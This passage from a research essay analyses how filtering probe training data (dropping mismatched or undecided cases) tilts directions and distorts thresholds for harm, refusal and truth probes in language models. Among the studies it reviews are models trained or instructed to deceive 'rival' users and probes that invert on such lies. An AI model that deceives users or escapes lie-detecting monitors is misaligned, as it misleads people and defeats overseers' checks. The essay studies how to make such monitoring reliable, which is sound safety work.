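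Other fitting methods don't avoid the error. Reflecting the kept requests in the line at 22.5° leaves their distribution and labels unchanged. LDA and penalised logistic regression each have a single best direction and treat the two axes alike, so both must give that line. Unpenalised logistic regression has no single best direction, because every direction from 0° to 45° separates the kept requests perfectly. On the dropped requests, however, accuracy falls from 100% at 0° to 0% at 45°. Fan and colleagues consider this situation and call the choice of direction insignificant because all the candidates separate the data equally well, but that holds only for the kept requests.

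The team might try to be more careful and also require the judge's score to be far from zero:

| Minimum distance of judge's score from zero | Requests kept | Direction of difference in means | Accuracy on kept requests | Accuracy where the judge was wrong | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 22.5° | 100% | 50% | 87.5% |
| 1 | 42% | 36.0° | 100% | 20% | 80% |
| 2 | 15% | 42.4° | 100% | 6% | 76% |
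| 3 | 3% | 44.5° | 100% | 1% | 75% |

The direction approaches 45° because a large total usually comes from both parts. For example, among requests with a total of 6, $t$ and $c$ average 3 each. At 45° the probe labels every request as the judge does, including those the judge got wrong, even though all of the probe's training labels were correct.

A filter that keeps only requests with $|t| > 1$ drops 68% of the data, far more than the 25% dropped by the harmful filter above, yet the direction stays exactly on $t$. Whether this filter keeps a request doesn't depend on $c$, so $c$ still averages zero in both classes. The difference in means grows from $(1.60, 0)$ to $(3.05, 0)$, which would make a steering vector longer without changing its direction. The harm therefore comes from confidence that partly depends on the cue, and the share of data dropped is a poor guide to the harm.

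In this example, the agreement filter can change what logistic regression learns, even though the label is a function of $t$ and the filter therefore selects on features alone. Zadrozny's result covers such selection only if every kind of request has some chance of being kept, and this filter drops every request on which the judge is wrong.

Suppose the team instead keeps a random tenth of those requests. No tilted direction can now separate all the kept data, and with enough of it, unpenalised logistic regression returns to $t$. The difference in means is still 20.1° from $t$, down from 22.5°, and LDA is 18.5° away. Counting each of the kept tenth ten times would return both methods to $t$. *Sample Selection Bias Correction Theory* (Cortes, Mohri and colleagues, 2008) proves that such reweighting is exact in expectation if the chances of selection are known and none is zero. A strict filter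 gives some requests no chance of selection, so reweighting can't correct for their absence.

Inspecting the kept data may not reveal the problem. Target and cue have opposite signs in half of the requests in the full data, and in a third of those kept by the agreement filter. A team that checked for harmful requests in mild language would find many, but none whose mild language outweighs its harmful purpose in the judge's score.

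### A threshold that the data leave open

Even when the direction is right, a filter can leave the threshold undetermined. Suppose each request has a single score, the scores are spread evenly from 0 to 10, and all requests above some unknown cut-off are harmful. A team removes the requests scoring from 4 to 7, the same range of stakes scores that McKenzie and colleagues removed from their training data. If every request below 4 is harmless and every one above 7 is harmful, any cut-off between 4 and 7 fits the remaining data.

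Any cut-off between 4 and 7 fits these data perfectly. A support vector machine would choose the midpoint, 5.5, which also minimizes the worst-case error. If the true cut-off is 4, the monitor misses the harmful requests between 4 and 5.5, and if it is 7, the monitor raises false alarms between 5.5 and 7. In both cases it misclassifies 15% of all requests, which is half of those the filter removed. Collecting a million more examples through the same filter would not narrow the range of possible cut-offs, and every cut-off in that range would score 100% on a test set filtered the same way. Hein makes the general point that useful predictions in a region without training data require some further assumption.

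The logistic formula is one such assumption, and sometimes it is enough. Suppose the probability of harm rises with the score $x$ as $\sigma(x - m)$, where $m$ is the unknown midpoint. If $m$ is 5, about 27% of requests at a score of 4 are harmful and 88% at a score of 7. If $m$ is 6, the figures are 12% and 73%. If the curve has this shape, we can estimate a midpoint inside the gap from the kept requests at its edges. This works only because those requests have mixed labels, and a filter for clear labels tends to remove that mixture too.

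### Probabilities that become too extreme

Removing the mix of labels can also ruin the probability scale. Let the score $x$ have a standard normal distribution, and let the true probability of harm be $\sigma(x)$, so the correct slope is 1. A request at $x = 0.2$ is harmful 55% of the time. If we drop every example whose label contradicts the sign of its score, assuming such labels are probably mistakes, we remove about 32% of the data, most of it near the boundary.

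All the remaining examples with positive scores are harmful and all those with negative scores are harmless. If the fitted slope is $\beta$, each example contributes $-\log \sigma(\beta |x|)$ to the loss. This falls whenever $\beta$ rises, so no finite slope minimizes the loss. As Fan and colleagues note, the maximum-likelihood estimate doesn't exist when the classes are completely separable. In practice, the slope keeps growing during fitting until a penalty on large weights or a limit on the number of steps stops it, so its final value reflects that penalty or limit rather than the frequency of harm.

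At a slope of 10, the request at $x = 0.2$ has an estimated probability of 0.88, and at a slope of 50 the estimate exceeds 0.9999. If a team sends requests with estimates between 0.1 and 0.9 to human reviewers, then in this deliberately noisy example it will send 97% of all requests at the correct slope and about 3.5% at a slope of 50. Changing the slope doesn't change the ranking, so AUROC can't be used to detect the error.

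The steep slope is correct if the dropped labels were annotators' mistakes, since every request at $x = 0.2$ would then be harmful and should get a probability near 1. If the labels instead reflected requests that look alike but differ in purpose, the slope is wrong because the filter removed the evidence that the correct label is uncertain. Weber-Genzel and colleagues found both kinds of label among those that automated methods flagged as suspicious, so a real filter probably removes some of each.

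### When a filter is harmless, and how real activations compare

For logistic regression, a filter leaves the direction unharmed, given enough data, if these conditions hold:

1. Among examples with the same activation, the chance of survival doesn't depend on the label, or the ratio between the two labels' chances is the same at every activation. In the second case the threshold needs a correction.
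2. The log-odds are linear in the activation, including in the region that the filter empties.
3. The kept examples are varied enough, and their classes overlap enough, to rule out the wrong directions and thresholds.

For the difference in means, the condition is instead that the line between the two class averages keeps its direction. The filter on $|t|$ met this condition even though it moved the averages. No method can recover calibrated probabilities from filtered data alone unless the first two conditions hold and the kept labels are still mixed.

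Some filters break the first condition by design. In Tyagi and Heimersheim's spam data, the filter keeps ordinary emails where the model's answer leans towards "No" but never keeps spam there, so the filter's term in the equation is infinite. A filter based on a judge's confidence is less drastic. An activation with thousands of numbers may well encode most of the information the judge used, so selection would depend mainly on features. This is less likely if the judge reads later parts of the conversation or consults outside sources.

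A probe with fewer examples than dimensions typically fails the third condition with or without a filter, because the training classes are separable and the data alone don't determine a direction. Teams usually add a penalty on the size of $w$, which does determine one. But a very strong penalty keeps $w$ near zero, so the model gives every example a probability of about one half, and every example has about equal weight in determining $w$. If the classes are equal in size, $w$ then points roughly along the difference in means. A heavily penalised probe therefore has the same weakness under covariate shift as the difference in means, even though it is formally a logistic regression.

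Cortes and colleagues prove that, for a family of penalised methods that includes support vector machines, changing the weights of the training examples can change the loss on any case only by a bounded amount. The bound applies to filters because dropping examples is the same as setting their weights to zero. It grows with the share of examples dropped and shrinks as the penalty gets stronger. But a strong penalty also makes all scores small, so the learned direction can change a lot even when the loss changes little.

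There is little evidence about these conditions from real activations, and most of it is indirect. Hai and Li (2026), in *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, trained probes on six open models to detect which demographic group a sentence mentions. When every sentence had an explicit marker, such as "man" or "woman", the AUROC was 1.000 for all 24 combinations of model and attribute. When only 30% of sentences had a marker, the AUROC fell to between 0.67 and 0.73.

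Most of that fall was unavoidable, because the researchers gave the unmarked sentences random labels. In 49% of pairs neither sentence has a marker, so a probe can do no better than chance on them. Even with every other pair ranked correctly, its AUROC is $0.51 + 0.49/2$, or about 0.755. The result shows that a perfect score on marked examples is a poor guide to the score on a mixed stream. It doesn't show that training on marked examples made the probe worse, since each probe was trained and tested on the same kind of mix.

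Hai and Li also found that the average unmarked sentence lay between the two class averages along the probe's direction in 22 of the 24 combinations, as doubtful cases do in the worked examples above. In the other two, religion in GPT-2 Medium and in GPT-2 Large, it lay slightly beyond one of the averages. There, a probe fitted only to marked sentences, with its threshold at the midpoint, would assign the average unmarked sentence to that religious group as firmly as it would a typical member. So a team can't assume that the cases it dropped will get middling scores.

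In an experiment closer to the worked example, Hai and Li resampled the training sentences so that gender correlated with whether a sentence described a profession or a personality trait. On test sentences without that correlation, the probe's AUROC fell from 0.699 when the training sentences had no correlation to 0.615 when the correlation was 0.8. The size of the effect is uncertain, because each intermediate level came from a single draw and the probe did slightly better at 0.2 than with no correlation. When every sentence had a marker, the effect disappeared because the probe's score was already at its ceiling. Hai and Li imposed the correlation directly, but a confidence filter that favours examples in which target and cue agree would create the same kind of correlation.

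## Probes for harm and truth trained without mismatched or undecided cases

Refusal is a likely misleading cue for a harm probe. Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones, so in most data a request is harmful exactly when the model refuses it. The post *harmfulness directions in olmo* shows a common way to find a harm direction, which is to take the difference in means between harmful prompts and ordinary instructions from the Alpaca dataset. A well-behaved model refuses most of the harmful prompts and answers most of the ordinary ones, so the resulting direction could represent harm, refusal or a blend of the two, and the labels aren't enough to tell which.

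Harmful requests that the model accepts and harmless requests that it refuses can show whether a probe detects harm or refusal. In these discordant cases, the property a probe should detect is present without the property that usually accompanies it, or the reverse. Removing requests like these tilted the direction in the two-feature example.

### Harmful requests that the model accepts

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, collected harmful and harmless requests, with both refused and accepted examples of each. They recorded activations at the last token of the user's request and at the last token of the whole prompt, after the markers that the chat format adds. At each position, they averaged the activations for refused harmful requests and, separately, for accepted harmless ones. They then checked which average was closer to the activations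 for the mismatched requests, meaning accepted harmful and refused harmless ones.

At the last token of the request, the activations grouped by whether the request was harmful. Harmful requests that the model accepted tended to lie closer to the refused harmful ones, and harmless requests that it refused lay closer to the accepted harmless ones. At the last token of the prompt, the activations grouped by whether the model went on to accept or refuse, so the accepted harmful requests lay closer to the accepted harmless ones, and the refused harmless requests lay closer to the refused harmful ones.

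The two averages came only from requests on which harm and refusal agreed, as in a dataset without discordant cases. Comparing an activation with two class averages is close to using a difference-in-means probe, so the same selected training data yield something like a harm probe at one position and a refusal probe a few tokens later. Both would do well on a test set without discordant cases. Zhao and colleagues tried several neighbouring tokens, and the comparison classified both kinds of discordant case correctly in all their models only at the last token of the request.

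Their post on *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* raises an objection to this reading. The model may accept some harmful requests because it misclassifies them as harmless. If so, the activations at the end of the prompt would still encode the model's assessment of harm rather than refusal.

Steering with either the harm direction or the refusal direction makes the models refuse harmless requests, so refusals don't distinguish the two. Zhao and colleagues therefore told the model what a user wanted, such as to make a cake, and asked whether the request could cause harm. The permitted answers were "Certainly" and "No", so judging the request harmful meant answering "Certainly". Without steering, the model answered "No" for the cake. Adding the harm direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

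That second result is weak evidence by itself, since a direction with no effect would also leave the answer at "No". In a more telling case from the slides by Zhao and colleagues, the unsteered answer for a plainly dangerous request was "Certainly", and adding the refusal direction changed it to "No". A direction that represented perceived harm should have kept the answer at "Certainly", so this one seems to push the model towards negative words whatever the question. In Llama 2, the cosine similarity between the two directions is only about 0.1, so they are about 84° apart.

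Zhao and colleagues also built a classifier, Latent Guard, from the grouping by harm. An online benchmark listing for their work gives it 93.9% accuracy on harmful requests that an unnamed model had accepted. With activations from Qwen2, Latent Guard correctly classified 75% of harmful requests phrased as persuasive arguments, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3 8B, a separate model trained to detect unsafe content. These test sets contain only harmful requests, so a classifier that flagged everything would score 100%. However, Zhao and colleagues report that Latent Guard was also particularly good at recognising harmless requests that models wrongly refuse, which is evidence that it does not simply flag everything.

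### When the true answer is also the expected one

A truth probe can fail more severely when its training data contain no mismatched cases. In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) built a game in which the system prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1, and the user asks for it. The model should give the true bit if the user is an ally and the opposite bit if the user is a rival. It answers with one of two letters, and the code linking letters to bits changes on every trial, so a probe can't succeed by predicting a particular letter.

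On ally trials the true bit and the prescribed answer are always the same, which Jayabahu calls perfect aliasing. A truth probe fitted to ally trials gets the same labels as a prescribed-answer probe, so the two probes are identical. On rival trials the two labels are opposites, so whenever the probe ranks a pair of trials correctly for one label, it ranks them wrongly for the other. Its AUROCs for the two labels must therefore add up to 1.

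Jayabahu collected 1,000 trials per run and fitted logistic regression to activations at the last token before the answer. One probe used about 350 ally trials, and the other used 700 ally and rival trials. Some models had learned to deceive rivals because training rewarded it, and others were instructed to. The table gives final-layer results on rival trials held out from training.

| Model | False answers to rivals | AUROC for the true bit, fitted to ally trials | AUROC for the true bit, fitted to both |
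|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, rewarded (three runs) | 100% | 0.006 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, rewarded | 100% | 0.056 | 1.000 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, rewarded | 99.6% | 0.023 | 1.000 |
| Gemma-2-9B, instructed | 79.7% | 0.015 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, rewarded, but gives every rival the same bit | 46.5% | 0.815 | 1.000 |
| Mistral-7B, rewarded, but gives every rival the same bit | 53.5% | 0.969 | 1.000 |

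The last column shows that a linear probe could still find the true bit, so the AUROC of 0.006 does not mean that the model had learned to hide the truth or had stopped representing it. The larger training set could account for some of the improvement, since Jayabahu did not compare training sets of equal size. But too little data would normally push an AUROC towards 0.5, not towards 0.

A simplified model shows how the inversion can arise, and why two of the models escaped it. Suppose an activation has two coordinates: the true bit $t$ and the model's answer $a$, each coded as $+1$ or $-1$, with the answer at twice the strength. The activation is then $(t, 2a)$. On ally trials $a = t$, so the class averages are $(1, 2)$ and $(-1, -2)$, and the difference in means is $(2, 4)$. The probe's score is

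$$s = 2t + 8a.$$

The probe's score is $2t + 8a$. For an ally, $a = t$, so the score is $10t$ and ranks every trial correctly. For a rival who gets the opposite bit, $a = -t$, so the score is $-6t$ and ranks every trial backwards. If the model instead gives all rivals the same bit, $8a$ is constant and the score ranks their trials correctly, because only $2t$ varies. If training includes equal numbers of ally and rival trials, the answer averages zero in both classes, the difference in means is $(2, 0)$, and the probe measures only $t$.

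In this model, the outcome depends on which of the two quantities is stronger where the probe is applied. Consistent with this, in the inverted cases that Jayabahu plots layer by layer, the probe fitted to ally trials scored 1.000 at some earlier layers and inverted only at later ones, closer to the answer. As with harm and refusal, the damage from training without discordant cases ranges from none to large, depending on where in the network the probe is applied.

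Testing on more ally trials would not have revealed the problem. In a version of the game without the letter code, Jayabahu compared two probes on Llama-3.1-8B, one fitted earlier to one wording of the system prompt and one refitted for another. Both classified every held-out ally trial correctly, but on the same rival trials the earlier probe had an AUROC of 0.986 and the refitted probe had an AUROC of 0.080.

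Perfect aliasing can also be a product of data cleaning. Some lie detectors learn from a model that has an instruction either to be honest or to deceive, and they use the instruction as the label. If the model lies at rate $d_h$ under the honest instruction and $d_d$ under the deceptive one, and each instruction covers half of the data, Jayabahu notes that the label matches what the model did at a rate of

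$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[(1 - d_h) + d_d\big].$$

With $d_h = 0.05$ and $d_d = 0.8$, the model obeys the instruction in 87.5% of examples. A careful team might drop the other 12.5% as mislabelled. Every remaining deceptive instruction would then come with a lie and every honest one with an honest answer, so the probe could learn to detect the instruction instead of the lie. Relabelling the dropped examples by what the model did would correct the same errors and keep the cases that separate lying from being told to lie.

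The game is much simpler than real oversight. Because the prompt states the bit, the probe may be detecting a copy of the input. Jayabahu also tried a version in which the model must work out the bit by comparing two quantities. On an instructed Gemma-2-9B, the probe fitted to both kinds of trial stayed at chance through layer 16 and reached 1.000 in later layers, while one fitted to ally trials scored 0.374 at layer 40 in a repeat run. The model deceived only about half of the rivals in that run, and attempts to train a reliable deceiver on this version failed. A larger practical obstacle is that fitting to both kinds of trial requires labelled examples of deception, which a team may not have if it has never caught the model it monitors lying.

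### Affirmative statements and their negations

Bürger and colleagues had already shown this kind of confusion with negated sentences in 2024. They found that a truth direction learned only from affirmative statements mixes general truth with something that reverses when a sentence is negated. An affirmative sentence such as "The city of Paris is in France" is true exactly when the city and the country belong together, while a negated sentence such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia" is true when they don't. A probe that detects whether two names belong together would therefore classify every affirmative statement correctly and every negated one incorrectly.

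Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, found that a truth probe can fail on negated statements in some layers of Llama-3.1-8B. From layer 4 onwards, a probe trained on affirmative statements about cities was nearly perfect on other affirmative statements. On negated statements, its AUROC was close to 0 in layers 4 to 10, which means it almost always ranked false statements above true ones. By the middle layers, a probe trained on the same data handled negation well. At layer 7, a direction that depends on negation explained about 38% of the variation related to truth, and a general truth direction explained about 10%. At layer 12, each explained about 33%, and in deeper layers the general direction explained more than the other.

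More capable models also seem to have less of this problem. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* trained probes on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on the negations. The probes beat chance on none of the topics in Llama-2-7B, on four in Llama-3.1-8B, on five in Llama-3.1-70B and on all six in its instruction-tuned version. Simple probes did about as well as complex ones in the stronger models, which the paper takes as a sign that the inconsistency lies in the weaker models and not in the probing method. As a control, replacing the weights of Llama-3.1-8B with random numbers lowered the AUROC on affirmative statements from 1.0 to between 0.50 and 0.58, so the probes were detecting something the model had learned.

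A monitor needs to do much better than chance, though. The result for Llama-3.1-8B also comes from layer 12, where Poulis and colleagues found the two directions still equally strong, so a deeper layer might have done better. Encouragingly, a probe can still work when its training data lacks one kind of example, if the model represents the two properties separately. A team can't assume that the model does this, but a few hundred negated sentences are enough to check.

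### Statements that are neither true nor false

Mismatched cases have clear labels. "Paris is not in Australia" is true, and a team could easily label thousands of such sentences. But neither label fits undecided cases, so a team that wants a clean true-or-false dataset has to leave them out.

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, propose a third label. Let $P(\phi)$ be the support that a model's internal knowledge gives to a statement $\phi$, and $P(\neg\phi)$ the support it gives to the negation. With two thresholds $\zeta$ and $\xi$, the statement is

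- true for the model if $P(\phi) \geq \zeta$,
- false for the model if $P(\neg\phi) \geq \xi$,
- neither if both fall short.

The third case, an undecided statement, is possible because low support for a statement doesn't imply high support for its negation. A probe with a single axis can't represent this case separately from true and false. If the average true statement scores 2 and the average false one −2, an undecided statement might score near 0, but it could just as well score 1.5, which the logistic function converts to an 82% probability of truth.

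Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad built three datasets, on city locations, medical treatments and word definitions. They made up names to create undecided examples, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate." A binary probe based on the difference in means scored such statements as confidently true or confidently false. Binary probes also gave confident scores to words such as "the", "city" and "of" at the start of a sentence, before the sentence contained a claim.

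Their alternative, sAwMIL, first fits a support vector machine to all the tokens in each statement, treating them as a bag in which only a few need to carry the signal. It then takes the highest-scoring tokens from the part of the sentence that completes the claim, such as "Latvia" in "The city of Riga is in Latvia", and fits a second support vector machine to those. The researchers train three of these probes, one to separate true statements from the rest, one for false statements and one for statements that are neither, and combine the three scores into probabilities.

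Finally, conformal prediction turns each result into a set of labels that contains the correct one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. A result is confident if its set contains only "true", for example, and uncertain if it contains both "true" and "neither". The guarantee holds only if new statements resemble those used to calibrate the procedure.

Across 16 open models, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad found a signal for "neither" that was distinct from those for true and false. The directions for true and false were also not exact opposites. The binary probes had no category for invented places, so their confident scores on them do not mean that the model represents those places as real.

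This comparison comes close to testing the effect of dropping undecided cases, but sAwMIL differs from the binary probes in its fitting method and the tokens it uses, as well as in having an extra class. Training the same true-against-the-rest probe with and without the invented statements would isolate their effect.

The invented statements are also unusually clear undecided cases, because no annotator would hesitate over whether Staakess is a known city. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad mention contested and underspecified claims as also belonging to the third class, but their examples include neither an underspecified sentence like "the chicken is ready to eat" nor a question about values. A probe that has learned to recognise made-up names may not help with either.

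### Moving the middle cases across the line

Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025), in *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, tested how much a truth probe depends on where its trainers put such statements. They applied their method, P-StaT, to 21 open models, using the same three subjects and adding fictional statements, such as "The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean." Many of these fictional names probably appeared in the models' training data, but the invented names hardly ever did.

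In one experiment, researchers first train a sAwMIL probe to separate true statements from all others, including false, fictional and invented ones. They then relabel one group of fictional or invented statements as true and retrain the probe. They measure the retraction rate, which is the share of actually true statements that the first probe classified as true and the second does not.

The probes hardly changed after the relabelling. Retraction rates stayed below 0.02 for city locations, 0.04 for medical treatments and 0.08 for word definitions. In one condition for word definitions, 3,500 invented statements were labelled "true" alongside 2,469 real truths, so most of that class was nonsense, but the probe still recognised more than 92% of the truths it had recognised before.

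Dies and colleagues ran a second experiment, which did not use probes. They put 100 of the fictional or invented statements into the prompt and asked the model whether a factually true statement was true, false or neither. For city locations, the median retraction rate was 0.27 with fictional statements and 0.51 or 0.53 with invented ones, depending on how the invented statements were made. For word definitions, it was 0.34 with fictional statements and 0.49 or 0.67 with invented ones.

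These much larger numbers measure the effect of the long, strange prompt, which changes the model's activations and its answers. Retraining a probe doesn't change the model, so only the probing figures bear on how the choice of training examples affects a probe. Those figures are partly reassuring, because they show that a probe can tolerate odd labels for middle cases. They don't show what happens if a team removes those cases, since every version of the probe trained on all of them under one label or another. And because the retraction rate counts only real truths, a probe could have a rate of zero and still be useless on the middle cases.

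One exploratory result is more worrying. Dies and colleagues had a language model look for themes among the retracted statements, and reviewed its suggestions by hand. In 12 of the 21 models, the themes included borderline relationships, such as "A violin is a string", which the dataset counts as true. In 10 models they included ambiguous names, such as Lima, which is a city in Ohio as well as the capital of Peru, and in 15 they included rare words. If that pattern is real, the retraction rate is higher than the average of a few per cent for exactly the statements on which an overseer would want help. The pattern would also fit the arithmetic of selection, since a biased sample first flips the verdicts closest to even odds.

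### Plausible falsehoods and harder questions

A probe can give an intermediate score to a claim that is clearly true or false. For example, the claim that a "luminiferous aether" carries light is false, but people once believed it, and it resembles real physics more than an arbitrary falsehood does. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, trained truth probes on 800 true and 800 false statements and applied them to claims like this one. They scaled the scores so that false statements averaged 0 and true ones averaged 1.

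After Llama 3.3 70B was fine-tuned to speak as various historical figures, falsehoods from the figure's era had an average truth-probe score of 0.43, compared with 0.86 for claims that are true today and were also accepted at the time. The fine-tuning had raised the score of the old falsehoods by only 0.05, so they apparently already scored well above ordinary falsehoods. With a threshold of 0.5, many of them would presumably pass as true. A probe trained on plainly true and plainly false statements would then perform worst on the falsehoods that people are most likely to believe.

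Training on more such falsehoods would help only if the model itself represents them as false. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) implanted false beliefs in models by fine-tuning them on tens of thousands of synthetic documents. The 24 falsehoods ranged from conceivable news events to "Gravity follows an inverse cube law". The models' internal representations of the plausible ones were often similar to those of genuine knowledge, while falsehoods that contradicted basic knowledge of the world stayed distinguishable from it.

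This is some evidence that honest mistakes would add little to an honesty probe's training because the model represents them like facts. It is only suggestive, though, because implanted beliefs may differ from naturally acquired ones.

A related problem is that a label can be certain even when the model struggles to work it out. Poulis and colleagues compared simple statements about cities with claims that require counting, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund." Probes trained on the simple statements transferred well to negations and to pairs of facts joined by "and", but poorly to counting over five cities. A probe trained on counting over two cities, which the model can do by checking each one, had an AUROC of 0.57 on the five-city task, compared with 0.82 for a probe trained on that task.

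Better training examples can close only the gap between 0.57 and 0.82. In arithmetic, the corresponding gap was sometimes small. When the prompt asked whether an equation with three operations was correct, even a probe trained on such equations reached only 0.59 on others of the same kind. A linear probe can't find a signal that isn't in linear form at that point in the network, whichever examples it is trained on. Results from cities and arithmetic aren't enough to show whether training on easy questions generally works well enough for harder ones. Poulis and colleagues point out that their harder statements are longer, so length may explain some of the decline.

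### Truth or likelihood

In all of these results, the "truth" probes may instead be detecting how likely or familiar a statement is. True statements are usually more common in training text and more probable to the model. When Dies and colleagues estimated familiarity from the models' word probabilities, true statements were the most familiar on average, followed by false, fictional and invented ones. A confidence filter strengthens this correlation. If a team keeps only the questions that a model answers correctly and by a wide margin, it discards the truths that the model finds unlikely and the falsehoods that it finds likely, which are the mismatched cases that would help distinguish truth from likelihood.

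von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, built tests from such cases and applied them to eight linear probes from earlier work. In the test for likelihood, the prompt contains worked examples with wrong answers and a scoring rule that rewards them, so that the model finds the next wrong answer more likely than the right one. A test for compliance asks for the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets and compares "(13)", which is correct but breaks the formatting rule, with "[11]", which is wrong but follows it. In the third test, the system prompt assigns the model a character who privately believes something false, such as that 7 × 6 = 13.

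Each of the eight probes failed at least one test. Many also failed to flag falsehoods that models produced while playing characters such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician, particularly when true and false answers appeared under the same character's prompt. Sturgeon and colleagues had found that playing a character changes a model's internal representation of truth only slightly. Both findings can be true if the model still represents the truth and the probes partly measure something else.

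Familiarity can't explain some of truth probes' successes, so the evidence is less damaging to them than it sounds. In Jayabahu's game, the secret bit is arbitrary, so "the flag is 1" is no more familiar when true than when false, yet a probe still recovered the bit perfectly. Poulis and colleagues trained a probe on single-operation equations such as "37 + 15 = 52", few of which a model can have memorised as facts. At layer 25, the probe separated true from false statements about cities with an average AUROC of 0.96.

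Likelihood is harder to rule out than familiarity. A model that can add will give "52" a higher probability than a wrong answer after "37 + 15 =", whether or not it has seen the equation before. *Not One Belief* (2026) fitted a truth probe to a model's first answers, froze it and kept applying it to the same questions as the user replied. In Qwen2.5-7B, the probe's score moved with the answer the model kept. Such a probe may measure the model's commitment to an answer, in which case it would be least useful when the model is committed to a mistake.

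Test data can also hide whether a successful probe follows the truth or the model's usual belief. Von Klinski and colleagues discarded questions that the ordinary assistant got wrong, so their role-play results can't distinguish the two. Tyagi and Heimersheim's filter on MASK has the same limitation.

Von Klinski and colleagues also trained a new linear probe on elementary facts, plus answers that conflict with an instruction. It passed all three tests and separated true from false answers better than any of the eight older probes. Those probes were also linear and differed mainly in their training data, so the added answers probably account for much of the improvement. But these mismatched cases have certain labels, and a probe that classifies "(13)" correctly may still give no useful result for a sentence with two readings.

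## Whether training on easy examples works for hard ones

Developers who train a probe on clear cases usually hope it will also work on harder ones. Several experiments suggest that it often does, which is the best argument against worrying about filters. If a tool trained on easy examples can still detect a property in hard ones, dropping the doubtful examples does little harm and avoids their unreliable labels.

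### From school questions to college questions

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, measured how much worse a language model performs when its training examples are easier than its test questions. They used four datasets: school science (ARC), high-school and college science and mathematics (a subset of MMLU), trivia that requires combining several facts (StrategyQA), and arithmetic word problems (GSM8k). They measured hardness in seven ways. Six reflect what people find hard: school grade, an expert's rating, the kind of thinking required, the number of reasoning steps, and the lengths of the question and the answer. The seventh is how badly four smaller models, each with about seven billion parameters, predict the correct answer.

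Their main result is a ratio of accuracies on hard test questions:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{A_{\text{easy}} - A_{\text{none}}}{A_{\text{hard}} - A_{\text{none}}}$$

The subscripts show whether the model was trained on easy examples, hard examples or neither. If a model scores 50% without training, 58% after training on easy examples and 60% after training on hard ones, easy data recovers 80% of the benefit of hard data.

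Llama-2-70b recovered between 70% and 100% on all four datasets when its prompt included eight or ten worked examples, but some of these estimates are much less precise than others. Recovery was 96% ± 10 percentage points (95% confidence interval) for school science ranked by grade, and 72% ± 93 points for StrategyQA, which is compatible with no recovery.

Hase and colleagues suggest that the model already has the relevant knowledge from pretraining and that a few examples of any difficulty are enough to bring it out. The examples seem to do more than show the format of an answer, because accuracy changed with their difficulty even when the format stayed the same.

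The evidence for linear probes is weaker. Hase and colleagues fitted each probe to only 160 questions, and they single out prompting and QLoRA, a memory-efficient form of fine-tuning, as the methods whose recovery stayed high across datasets. Even training on questions of all difficulty levels improved accuracy only slightly with probes. On the MMLU subset, a probe trained this way scored 53.0%, compared with 48.3% for the model without training. The gain was 3.5 points on ARC and 6.4 on StrategyQA. Recovering 70% of gains this small, rather than all of them, lowers accuracy by only one or two points.

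These probes also had an easier task than a monitor does. A probe scored each possible answer to a question and chose the highest, so its choice wouldn't change if all the scores rose or fell by the same amount on hard questions. A monitor compares the score of a single request with a fixed threshold, so the same shift could make it miss harmful requests or raise false alarms. The experiment is therefore evidence that a direction learned from easy questions works on hard ones, but it didn't test whether a threshold set on easy questions does.

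Experiments with linear probes give good evidence that easy questions can be the better training data when hard ones cost more to label or have noisier labels. If a hard question costs twice as much to label as an easy one, spending the same budget on easy questions gave better accuracy on hard ones more often than not. If hard questions are mislabeled twice as often, easy questions were the better choice on the MMLU subset once 10% of easy labels and 20% of hard labels were wrong. Such error rates are realistic, since experts answer at most about 72% of questions correctly in GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. A team may therefore do better to leave out its doubtful examples if their labels are much noisier than those of its clear ones.

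Easy examples helped less as the gap in difficulty between them and the test questions grew. On college science questions, eighth-grade examples in the prompt gave 74% of the benefit of college examples, and third-grade examples gave 57%.

### Probes for a model that gives wrong answers

An overseer may need a probe most when the questions are hard and the model's answers are unreliable. Mallen and colleagues tested probes under both conditions. They fine-tuned eight models on each of 12 datasets to answer correctly when the prompt contains the name "Alice" and to make systematic errors when it contains "Bob". For example, a model learns to accept a sum whose first digit is one too high when the prompt mentions Bob. They trained probes on Alice's prompts from the easiest quarter of each dataset and tested them on Bob's prompts from the hardest quarter.

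They also measured recovery, but with different endpoints. The floor is the AUROC of a probe trained on Bob's wrong answers, and the ceiling is that of a probe trained on correct answers to Alice's prompts. The best method was logistic regression on contrast pairs, which are two copies of a prompt, one ending in the answer "true" and the other in "false". Its average AUROC was 0.79, between a floor of 0.53 and a ceiling of 0.87, so it recovered 75% of the gap. When the training and test questions covered all levels of difficulty, the same method recovered 89%. The average hides large differences between datasets:

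| Dataset | Recovery, all levels of difficulty | Recovery, easiest quarter to hardest quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a city is in the northern hemisphere | 91% | 92% |
| Sentiment of product reviews | 92% | 92% |
| Modular addition | 71% | 73% |
| Multiplication | 90% | 88% |
| Squaring | 80% | 75% |
| Addition | 92% | 81% |
| Whether one sentence implies another | 98% | 86% |
| School science questions | 77% | 40% |
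| Subtraction | 94% | 49% |

Training on easy questions lowered the result by five points or less on five of the nine datasets, but by about 40 points on subtraction and science questions. A team could not have predicted from the subject matter that subtraction would fail and multiplication would succeed. For two more datasets, on capital cities and book authors, the floor and ceiling were too close together for the percentages to mean much.

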